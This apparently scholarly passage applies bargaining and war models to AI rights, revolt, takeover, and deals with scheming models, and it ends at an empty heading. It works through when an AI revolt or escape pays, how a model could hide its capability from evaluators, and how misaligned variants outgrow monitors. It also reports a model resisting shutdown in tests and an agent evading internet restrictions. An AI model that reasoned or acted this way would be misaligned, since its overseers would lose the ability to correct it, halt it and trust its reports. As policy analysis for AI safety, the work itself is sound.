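Humans who grant AI systems rights in exchange for limits may lose their leverage by doing so. Most of the examples so far fix each side's chance of winning in advance, regardless of what the two sides agree to. Property and contract rights don't fit that assumption well, because an AI system with a bank account can buy things that make it stronger. Salib and Goldstein think it could buy data and computing power for research that improves its own abilities. It could also buy weapons or political influence, as people do.

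AI systems may well grow stronger without any concession, because developers train better ones. The earlier arguments for granting rights are unaffected if rights would add little to this growth, but if rights would add a lot, humans could create the shift in power that they hoped to manage.

### Giving ground in small steps

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain over territory, which they value both for itself and because it helps them win wars. In each period, one state demands a new division and the other accepts or fights. If the second state fights, its odds depend on what each side held in the previous period, so accepting a loss now lowers its odds in the next period. Powell (2006) gives the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as an example of such bargaining.

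Fearon proves that the responding state doesn't fight at once, even though every concession invites a larger demand. The proof assumes that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, that neither enjoys risk, and that the odds of winning a war change smoothly with the territory each holds. The demanding state can then always find a slice so small that the other would rather give it up than fight. It prefers to take that slice because war would leave it worse off.

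Suppose each state holds half the territory and has a chance of winning a war equal to its share. As before, the discount factor is 0.9 and a war costs each side 0.1 per period. The responding state can expect 4.0 from fighting. Giving up a slice of 0.01 is also worth 4.0, because the state keeps 0.49 this period and can still fight next period at slightly worse odds, so it accepts. It faces the same choice every period, and after fifty periods it has nothing left.

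The responding state never makes a mistake in this example. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values a loss fifty periods away at only about half a per cent of its size. If the discount factor were 0.99, the state would concede a tenth as fast, but it would still eventually disappear.

Whether the losses stop depends on how much territory affects the odds. The table applies Fearon's equation to invented numbers. It assumes that equal shares give equal odds and that the rate in the left column holds except near the extremes.

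| Gain in the chance of winning from another 0.1 of territory | Demanding state starts with 0.5 | Demanding state starts with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ends with 0.7 | Ends with 0.7 |
| 0.1 | Ends with everything | Ends with everything |
| 0.2 | Ends with everything | Ends with 0.1 |

When territory matters little (what scholars of international relations call defence dominance), a shrinking state remains hard to defeat, so the demands stop. When territory matters a great deal (offence dominance), one side almost disappears, and which side it is depends on the starting point.

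Fearon's result is a reason to worry less about war, but humans could still lose most of what they have through a series of concessions, each too small to fight over. Humans would be safer if extra wealth made an AI system only slightly more dangerous.

War becomes possible again when a small concession sharply raises the demanding state's chance of winning. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a river or mountain range. Suppose the demanding state holds 40% of the territory, up to the river, and has a 60% chance of winning a war. It can expect 5.0 from war and only 4.0 from the status quo, so it demands more. Any foothold across the river would raise its chance of winning to 90%. The responding state can expect 3.0 from fighting now, but only about 0.6 if it gives up the foothold and bargains from the weaker position. It therefore fights, although both states would prefer a split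 of 5.5 for the demanding state and 4.5 for the responding state to war.

Humans can grant AI systems computing time in amounts as small as they like. Granting them a data centre with its own power supply might instead shift power sharply in a single step, if it allowed them to keep running when humans tried to switch them off.

### A right that makes the next revolt stronger

Concessions have a similar effect in Paine's model of power sharing. The ruler can grant a permanent floor, which also raises the opposition's chance of winning a revolt. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect. The opposition can revolt only when the threat is high. A revolt permanently destroys part of the benefit, and the loser gets nothing.

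Medieval kings were short of money, so they rewarded supporters with estates, which gave noble families wealth and soldiers that the king didn't control. For centuries, the strongest French duchies were more powerful than the monarchy. In Chad, a power-sharing agreement of 1979 divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982.

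A ruler may refuse to share power because doing so would strengthen the opposition too much, even though he knows that a revolt will follow. In Paine's illustrative numbers, a revolt destroys a quarter of the benefit, and the opposition has a 0.6 chance of winning before it gets any right. If the ruler lets the opposition revolt, he can expect 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 per period. If the right raises the opposition's chance to 0.8, the opposition can insist on 0.60 and the ruler keeps 0.40, so he grants it. If the right raises that chance to 0.95, he keeps only about 0.29 and prefers the revolt, as he does whenever the right would raise the chance above about 0.93.

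The size of the floor doesn't affect this choice, because a ruler who grants a higher floor can give correspondingly less in dangerous periods. But he can't recover the odds he has given up.

Both sides would gain if the opposition could promise to bargain as though its chance had risen only to 0.7. The opposition would get 0.525 per period instead of the 0.45 it could expect from revolting, and the ruler would get 0.475 instead of 0.30. But the opposition would have no reason to keep this promise once it was stronger. In solving his own commitment problem, the ruler has created one for the opposition, the same one that leads to preventive war.

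The threat-enhancing effect also causes the stand-off described earlier, in which the opposition sometimes accepts a payment and waits for a right. Suppose the discount factor is 0.85 and the right raises the opposition's chance from 0.6 to 0.8. If the threat is high in fewer than about 18 per cent of periods, the opposition will revolt whenever the ruler refuses to share power, so he shares it at once. If the threat is high in more than about 35 per cent of periods, temporary payments are enough. The stand-off occurs between these figures, in a range that wouldn't exist if the right didn't make the opposition stronger.

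Extra power can also help the opposition keep what it has won. In an extension of the model, the ruler can sometimes cancel the right in a quiet period. Suppose the threat is high in only one period out of twenty, and the ruler could cancel in 35 per cent of quiet periods if the right gave the opposition no extra strength. The opposition would then turn down even the entire benefit, because it would expect to lose it soon.

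Paine assumes that a stronger opposition leaves the ruler fewer chances to cancel a right. With his illustrative numbers, the opposition will accept some right once it raises their chance of winning to about 0.84. The ruler prefers a revolt if that chance exceeds 0.93, so a workable right has to keep it in the narrow range between the two.

Some concessions barely shift power. Paine mentions public employment, housing and education, which may even make people more dependent on the state. The closest equivalent for an AI system might be a guaranteed amount of computing time in data centres that humans run. This would strengthen the system less than owning the hardware would, but humans could cut off its access more easily.

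### The numerical example with a growing threat

The earlier example of a transitory threat can show how much the threat-enhancing effect might raise the concessions needed for peace. This is a simple illustration, not Paine's model. In that example, a revolt was worth 0.6 per period, the threat was high in one period out of five, and the excluded party needed a floor of about 0.44 in quiet periods.

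Now suppose that a floor of b adds kb to the per-period value of any later revolt. The number k measures how far the excluded party can turn income into strength. Peace has to be worth at least as much as the stronger revolt, so the condition becomes

0.28 + 0.72b ≥ 0.6 + kb.

The floor must therefore be at least 0.32/(0.72 − k).

| k | Floor needed in quiet periods | What the incumbent keeps, out of 10 |
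|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | No floor is enough | – |

An incumbent that ignored the effect and granted a floor of 0.44 would only postpone the revolt. If k is 0.2, a revolt at the next high threat is worth about 0.69 per period, while peace is worth only 0.60.

In the last row, a revolt can bring the excluded party more than the whole benefit of 1, perhaps because that party could do more with the resources by itself. If a revolt can't bring in more than 1, handing over everything will still prevent it, as it always does in Paine's basic model.

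Force also becomes more attractive. In the original example, the incumbent preferred maintaining an army to granting the right if the army cost less than 0.6 per period. With k at 0.2, that threshold rises to about 0.72.

### When AI rights would add to the danger

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make AI systems more dangerous, but only if three conditions hold. The system that receives the rights must be moderately powerful. It must be able to use those rights to become significantly stronger. And it must become so strong that it can attack humans with almost no loss to itself and has nothing left to gain from trading with them.

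Salib and Goldstein think rights make little difference to weaker or stronger systems. If a system needed only some extra money to become a serious threat, they wouldn't call it weak, because it could already try to get resources by making promises to people or copying itself across the internet.

In the model, conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can't make it more likely. Rights can only delay the conflict and make it worse. Humans might have won an early war and learned from it, but could instead face a later war they had no hope of winning.

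The argument depends heavily on what would happen without rights. Suppose humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning an early war, and that rights bring lasting peace unless the system uses them to become unbeatable, in which case humans lose. If war is certain without rights, humans face a 40 per cent chance of defeat, so rights make them safer as long as the chance of the system becoming unbeatable is below 40 per cent. If war without rights is only 50 per cent likely, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Since a rising system has reason to wait, Salib and Goldstein may be too pessimistic about what would happen without rights, which would make rights look safer than they are.

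Their third condition is also stricter than necessary, because an AI system could come to expect more from attacking than from trading while an attack is still expensive and trade is still profitable.

Humans can also end up worse off without losing a war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. If rights raised the AI systems' chance of winning to 90 per cent, peace would still be possible, but the systems would insist on at least 72 per cent of the resources, leaving humans with at most 28 per cent.

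### Duties, excluded rights and human defences

Salib and Goldstein's main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. It could also forbid them from getting better at particular tasks that humans still do best, so that they would continue to need human workers. This last duty would deprive humans of the benefits of better AI systems in those fields.

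Ordinary damages wouldn't deter violations, because a system that secretly improves itself may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much closer the violation brought the system to a point where humans could no longer govern it. Such penalties would seem harsh for the offence. If they were too harsh, AI systems would find honest trade too risky, and the reason for granting the rights would disappear.

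They would also withhold three rights that people often have. A right to self-improvement could suddenly change the balance of power, and humans who expected that would have less reason to honour the other rights they had granted. A right to reproduce would allow AI systems to outnumber humans quickly, since copying software takes almost no effort, and large numbers of identical copies might coordinate an attack. Broad privacy rights would help systems develop dangerous abilities unseen and make it harder for humans to judge a system's strength, and such misjudgements can cause war.

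AI systems may be able to use their remaining rights to get around these limits. A system with no right to improve itself could still pay a company to train a better model, or hire people to lobby for it. The law would have to restrict what AI systems could buy as well as what they could do, and each restriction would remove some of the trade that is supposed to keep the peace.

Humans could also try to grow stronger. In Salib and Goldstein's account, peace depends on the balance of power between the two sides, so humans might preserve it by improving their defences as fast as AI systems improve. They might also learn new skills that AI systems would pay for, using wages as a guide. AI systems might even invest in human abilities, for example through brain–computer interfaces, much as American firms build up workforces abroad. But Salib and Goldstein worry that people may not be able to retrain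 fast enough. Many American workers never recovered from competition with China in the early 2000s, and AI could make skills obsolete in years, whereas earlier changes took decades.

### Why a rising party might accept limits

An AI system might accept limits willingly if the alternative were worse. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength to reassure its rival. In his model, two states can bargain over military resources as well as territory. He proves that they never go to war, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

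In the earlier example of preventive war, the incumbent attacked because the excluded party's chance of winning was about to jump from 0.2 to 0.8. The attack left the excluded party with a payoff of 1.0. If the excluded party could limit its chance to 0.43, the incumbent would accept the change, and the excluded party would get about 3.0. Nobody would have to trust a promise, because a party with a chance of 0.43 can't extract as much as it could with a chance of 0.8.

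When AI development doubled the total benefit, humans preferred a permanent halt unless a binding agreement assured them about 0.89 per period. Limiting the AI systems' chance of winning to about 0.65 could also secure that amount without an agreement, as long as the benefit still doubled.

States have sometimes limited their own military power to avoid alarming rivals. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fastest, scrapped new battleships to calm its rivals. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, since a state that expects trouble may never start building.

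The proof assumes that weapons are good only for fighting. Giving up power is much harder when its source also produces wealth. China, for example, might not want to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI capabilities are probably more like economic growth than battleships.

Fearon's smooth concessions can still prevent war in this case, but Chadefaux shows that they may fail if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. Suppose there are only two periods, and the declining side needs 0.78 of the benefit today to remain strong enough tomorrow. Under peace, the rising side would get 0.22 today and 0.68 tomorrow, compared with an expected 0.3 today and 0.4 tomorrow from fighting. It prefers peace if it weighs both periods equally, but it fights if it cares only about today.

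An AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon might be impatient, while humans worry about their grandchildren. Such a system would be a poor partner for an agreement that benefited it mostly in later years.

Rivals also make limits harder to accept. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux shows that this can make war with the first neighbour the better choice. An AI system that accepted limits might similarly lose business, or something more important, to systems that hadn't. Limits would be easier to accept if they applied to every system at once.

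### Who would enforce the limits?

In his model, Chadefaux assumes that a state which gives up resources really loses them, but in practice someone has to check. He points to the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and other countries set up in 1951, partly to prevent another war. It placed coal and steel, both essential to warfare, under a common High Authority, which monitored production and could impose fines. The Authority had no army, but its monitoring gave early warning, and any lasting violation would look deliberate.

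An AI system can't hand back what it has learned, just as an army can't hand over its morale or experience. But Chadefaux thinks that such intangible strengths count mainly in combination with material ones, such as coal and steel, which other parties can measure and limit. For AI systems, the material strengths might be advanced chips and electricity. Limits on these would be less reassuring if AI systems learned to do much more with the same hardware.

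Limits might also hold without any outside authority. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models a ruler who occasionally gets a chance to seize more power and an opposition that occasionally gets a chance to fight. Under some conditions, the ruler stops well short of the most power physically possible, because the opposition would fight if the ruler went further. AI systems would be the ruler, since their power might grow, and humans would be the opposition.

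Luo finds that no such limit can hold if the greatest power available is extremely high. Where limits are possible, several may work, and the two sides have to settle on the same one. They may fail to settle on any unless the greatest power available is quite low. If each side suspects the other's intentions, the suspicion can prove correct and lead to an avoidable conflict.

In Luo's model, the opposition always knows exactly how powerful the ruler has become. Humans would have to estimate an AI system's power from records and inspections, and a system planning to cross the limit would have a strong reason to falsify them.

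## Whether the threat from AI systems is transitory or rising

A limit on future power makes sense for a party that is growing stronger. AI systems as a class are growing stronger, since each generation can do more than the one before. But a particular model's abilities change little once training ends, and its developer will eventually replace it with a successor that may have other goals. Any use of force by the model would have to succeed before then. AI systems may therefore pose a rising threat as a class even though each model poses a transitory one.

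Developers replace AI models routinely and often quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, between early February and mid-April 2026. Developers might replace a misaligned model sooner. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

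### A model that expects a successor

Suppose, as before, that the benefit is 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and a successful revolt brings 0.6 per period forever, which is worth 6.0. The excluded party is now a single AI model, and a revolt would protect it from replacement. If it does not revolt, its developer gives it the whole benefit for as long as it is in service. After each period there is a 50 per cent chance that a successor with different goals replaces it, after which it gets nothing.

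Each further period of service counts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the one before, so peace is worth 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, to the model. That is about 4.2 too little to prevent a revolt. The developer is already handing over all it has, so it can make up the difference only with a claim that outlasts replacement. A claim that yielded c in every period after replacement would be worth about 8.2c to the model today, so c must be about 4.2/8.2, or 0.51.

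| Chance of replacement each period | Value of the whole benefit while in service | Payment needed after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | None |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.54 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. A claim becomes necessary when the risk of replacement reaches about 7 per cent. The threshold for the risk of cancellation was the same in the earlier example of a right to the whole benefit, because a model loses as much when a successor displaces it as when humans cancel its rights.

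The size of the payment depends heavily on whether successors share the model's goals. If each successor has an 80 per cent chance of sharing them, a 50 per cent chance of replacement means only a 10 per cent chance of losing what the model cares about, and the payment falls to 0.16. Above about 85 per cent, no payment is needed, because the model is confident enough in its successors to wait, as the class would.

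The example also assumes that a revolt is sure to succeed. If failure leaves the model with nothing, a model that receives the whole benefit in service will revolt only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, revolt is worth 0.06, and a benefit of about 0.03 per period is enough to make service the better option. A closing opportunity to revolt is therefore dangerous only if the revolt had a good chance of success.

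### Which AI would be the party?

A particular model may be too large a unit for judging whether the threat is transitory or rising. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) raises the question of whether humans would be bargaining with one conversation, a persona or the underlying model, and whether a promise made in one conversation would bind the others. A system that carried no plans from one conversation to the next would have no reason to worry about an opportunity closing later, because its future would end with the conversation.

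Alexa Pan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks such incoherence rules out fewer deals than it seems to. In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, she says the simplest deals require only that the AI behave better when humans make an offer and respond to whether they honour it. That may be enough to buy a single piece of information, but a promise not to revolt would require much more consistency.

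The class's problem is instead that its membership changes. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the misaligned variants and remove part of their resources. Misaligned variants spread if their expected loss from monitoring is smaller than the share aligned variants give away. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 per cent. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and remove 30 per cent of the resources of those they catch, the expected loss is 15 per cent, and misaligned variants take over.

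If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the population has a tipping point. Suppose the monitors would catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and would remove half of the resources of those they caught. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. Humans who reached an agreement with this year's AI systems could later be dealing with quite different ones, even if no individual system had changed.

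### Deals with early misaligned models

Some AI safety researchers want to use the conflict of interest between a model and its successors. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, consider misaligned models that act strategically but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. To keep any influence, it needs a successor that takes power and is willing to further its goals.

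They doubt that a model could count on this. Its successors might happen to share its goals, but developers could make that less likely by changing the training data between generations. The model might secretly try to shape its successor's goals, but its own developer had just failed to shape the model's goals despite having far more freedom to work. Or it might help a successor in the hope of a reward, but it can't reach an agreement with a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer now.

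Under the proposed deal, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model demonstrates that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, and reports security holes or secret signals that its copies use to coordinate. Most of the money stays in escrow until humans have better tools for checking whether the model did what it agreed to do.

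This claim would continue after the AI is replaced, but the franchise model's reason for granting such a claim doesn't apply here. If a revolt had a 1 per cent chance of success, a modest payment during service would be enough to prevent it. But humans also want misaligned models to admit that they are misaligned. A model that does so gives its developer a reason to retrain it or take it out of service, so a reward that ended with its service would be worth little. Peter Salib told Transformer that even a deal that went to plan could be a bad one for the AI, because it would lose its chance to contribute anything afterwards.

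The later the reward starts, the larger it has to be. In the numerical example, a claim that began five periods after replacement would have to pay 0.87 per period instead of 0.51, and one that began ten periods after would have to pay more than the entire benefit. Stastny and colleagues accept that late payment doesn't suit an AI that strongly prefers to have resources now.

Finnveden (2025), in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, explains why such deals are more promising with individual models than with AI systems as a class. Suppose all AI systems share the same goals and always value more resources, and humans sincerely offer them half of everything. If humans have a 50 per cent chance of keeping the promise, and the AI systems halve the offer's value again because they can't trust the evidence, the offer is worth about an eighth of the total to them. Finnveden thinks it might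 prevent a takeover attempt that had a 10 per cent chance of success. It would soon be too little for a class whose chances of success keep rising.

AI systems with different goals can be won over with smaller offers. If ten such systems had a 50 per cent chance of taking over together, and each was equally likely to end up in charge, the attempt would be worth 5 per cent of all resources to each. Humans could instead offer one of them 12 per cent in return for evidence of the plot. If it thinks humans have an even chance of keeping their promise, the offer is worth 6 per cent to it. If its evidence let humans prevent the takeover, they would keep 88 per cent of resources instead of an expected 50. The calculation fails if the systems can agree to share the gains, but they would have as much trouble trusting one another as they have trusting humans.

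The time for such deals may be short. Pan describes a case where one generation of AI is so well controlled that its developer gets everything it wants without giving anything in return, and the next is so capable that nothing the developer can credibly offer is enough. If progress is fast, there may be almost no time between the two. She also notes that the negotiators may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. A company can offer money or computing time, but it can't commit future generations of people to share their resources.

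Badly designed rewards could also cause the scheming they are meant to reveal. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming, which might give a model a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Finnveden roughly estimates that an ambitious programme, in which a leading company promised 10 per cent of its equity to AI systems, could reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 0.1 percentage points, but he warns against taking the numbers at face value. Most of this small reduction comes from scenarios in which humans would otherwise not know that their AI systems were misaligned.

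### Keeping the weights of retired models

A model can be rewarded only if it still exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but it does not commit to acting on them.

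In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values, and misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid shutdown. A closing opportunity should produce this pattern, because a model loses much less if its successor shares its values.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users and, at the model's request, giving it somewhere to publish essays. It did not promise other models the same, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

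A promise of bare survival is weak because stored weights provide no payoff by themselves. A reader of Finnveden's notes remarked that a system in a vault can no more fetch the coffee than a dead one can. In the example, the model needed 0.51 per period after replacement, but storage gives it only the possibility that someone will run it again. The essay *Model weight preservation* similarly judges Anthropic's policy good as a precedent but doubtful as a direct intervention.

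Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is also weakest for the models that could do the most harm. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines a developer that has to quickly shut down an AI with dangerous abilities in biological weapons or self-improvement. Keeping the weights might be reckless, because thieves could steal them or another AI could smuggle them out. He concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise. A model strong enough to have a real chance of revolt could foresee this, so the promise would reassure it less than it reassures a harmless model.

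### How fast the class is improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Task length here means the time a human expert would need. Leading models' horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR re-estimated 14 models' horizons on a larger set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

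Since May 2026, METR has warned that values of this measure above 16 hours are unreliable, because its tasks are too short to separate the strongest models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Models continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a computer can mark, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

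Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the same upward trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167.

Progress may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this estimate was also very uncertain.

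A change of this size is enough to cause an attack in the preventive-war model. In the nine-step rise described earlier, the incumbent slightly preferred peace to an attack worth 7.0. At about twice the speed, the rise takes five steps and peace is worth about 5.9, so the incumbent attacks. This holds only if power grows as fast as the test scores do.

### Why capability is not the power to revolt

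There are good reasons to think METR's results don't carry over to most jobs. METR says its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people and much vaguer goals, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance on real research is widening. Using OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, he finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied. He says that tests a computer can mark favour tidy problems. METR's researchers acknowledge a similar limitation in their Anthropic study, since its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.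 The OpenAI data are also an imperfect guide, because they depend on how staff at one company choose to work as well as on what the AI can do.

Reliability matters more in a revolt than in a test. If an escape requires ten steps and a single detected failure ends the attempt, an agent that succeeds at each step half of the time will escape about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step, it will escape 11 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore add much more to an agent's power than years of progress on tasks it already performs well, which could add almost nothing. METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99 per cent reliability, which would require many more tasks to measure.

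The weakest skill a revolt requires also limits its chance of success. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A plan that required even one of the tasks GPT-5 always failed would fail on every attempt. Some parts of a revolt, such as breaking into a server, resemble METR's tasks in that the attacker soon learns whether it has succeeded. Other parts, such as judging what humans suspect or whom to trust, are closer to the work at which models still lag.

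AI systems are clearly becoming more capable. This makes it reasonable to infer that their power to revolt is also rising, but the speed of that rise is much less certain and could be uneven.

### Can both sides see the rise coming?

The models assume that both sides foresee the rise, but recent forecasts of AI progress, though right about its direction, have not been very accurate about its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, before the Anthropic study, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

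Humans don't all see the same evidence. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 times, while METR's index figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Infobae notes that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, on the grounds that it might help competitors. A developer may therefore know about a shift in power well before governments or the public do.

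Cheating makes the measurements harder to interpret. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model sometimes exploited flaws in a test to find hidden answers, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

An AI system might have a reason to lower its evaluation scores rather than cheat to raise them. Mohseni considers a case where humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. The AI can conceal its ability at some cost, and an evaluation detects the concealment with probability η. If continuing is worth V to the AI, it gains from concealment whenever the cost is less than (1 − η)V.

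In the earlier example of a halt, the excluded party could expect 6.3 if its rise continued and 1.0 if humans stopped it, so V is 5.3. If evaluators catch 60 per cent of attempts at concealment, the expected gain from an attempt is about 2.1. If an attempt lowers the AI's payoff by only 0.5, evaluators would have to catch more than about 91 per cent of attempts to deter concealment.

Mohseni proves that, under these conditions, every highly capable AI hides its ability, whatever its alignment. The proof assumes that capability and alignment are independent, and that highly capable AIs are rare enough that humans would not halt an AI that looks weak. Well-meaning AIs also hide their ability because they value what they could do if development continued. Humans therefore cannot infer bad intentions from a hidden ability or weakness from a low score. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision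 to halt on capability alone.

The result depends on who the excluded party is. Mohseni's AI benefits if development continues, as the class does, but a model that expects a successor with different goals may be better off if development stops. In the replacement example, suppose the model receives 0.1 per period while in service. With a 50 per cent chance of replacement each period, these payments are worth about 0.18. They would be worth 1.0 if a halt meant that no successor was ever trained and the model stayed in service. Such a model has a reason to reveal how capable AI has become, provided that humans respond by cancelling its successor and not by deleting the model itself.

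### What the 2026 pauses show about halting

If the threat from AI systems is rising, humans may eventually lose the ability to halt AI development. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers paused some of their own work. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

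Later in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These decisions show that developers could still stop particular training runs and were willing to give something up to do so. They are weaker evidence that humans could halt the rise of AI systems as a class. Anthropic's pause came in the same year that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Pausing part of the training for a few weeks would barely affect a yearly figure, but it clearly didn't reverse the trend. METR's researchers also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, although they had changed their minds about this several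 times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

The halt in the preventive-war example is permanent and binds every developer, whereas each of these companies paused only its own work and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

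## What history and laboratory experiments show

A pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of how people behave when they expect to lose power for good. Researchers have gathered better evidence by testing the franchise model on nineteenth-century Europe, where rulers did share power, and the preventive-war model on people bargaining for money in a laboratory. The historical cases had real stakes, but their outcomes have rival explanations. Those are easier to rule out in the laboratory, where participants have far less to lose.

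### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a successful concession prevents the revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measure it by counting revolutions in other countries. An uprising in a neighbouring country should encourage would-be revolutionaries at home and frighten their rulers. English newspapers reported the Paris revolution of July 1830 on 3 August, so news travelled fast enough to have this effect.

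The data run from 1820 to 1938. They include the share of men who could vote each year in 12 Western European countries, and the dates of reforms that gave the vote to new social classes in a wider group of 21. An episode counts as revolutionary if, for a month or more, at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state. There are 42 such episodes, and the main analysis uses the 16 major ones.

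One more revolution in Europe is associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who can vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a suffrage reform. For a country with a 5 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, the higher odds would mean a chance of about 8.4 per cent.

Countries that were about to reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured influences could explain away their main result only if they mattered 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones, such as income, war and inequality. A harder problem is that revolutions spread ideas as well as fear. A government might widen the vote after a revolution next door because its ministers had come to believe in wider voting. Aidt and Jensen control for the spread of Enlightenment ideas, but any such control is unlikely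 to be complete.

The result supports the general claim that fear leads rulers to concede. It doesn't explain why a ruler would grant a lasting right when a payment might be enough, which is the part of the franchise model that matters most for AI systems. Aidt and Jensen deliberately leave payments out of their model. Almost any theory in which rulers respond to unrest predicts more reform, more payments and more repression in dangerous years.

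In their model, unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's, nobody knows for certain whether a revolt would succeed, so both sides learn from events abroad. A revolution can therefore break out because a ruler thought the danger too small to justify a concession. Even a failed revolt can spread, since it shows that the rebels had some reason for hope.

AI systems could learn from one another in the same way. If one copy of a model escaped from its developer, other copies under the same monitoring would learn far more from the escape than a Danish liberal could from events in Paris. Other developers would learn from it too, so an escape at one company could change what several others were willing to concede or how much they spent on control.

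### Did frequent unrest bring fewer rights?

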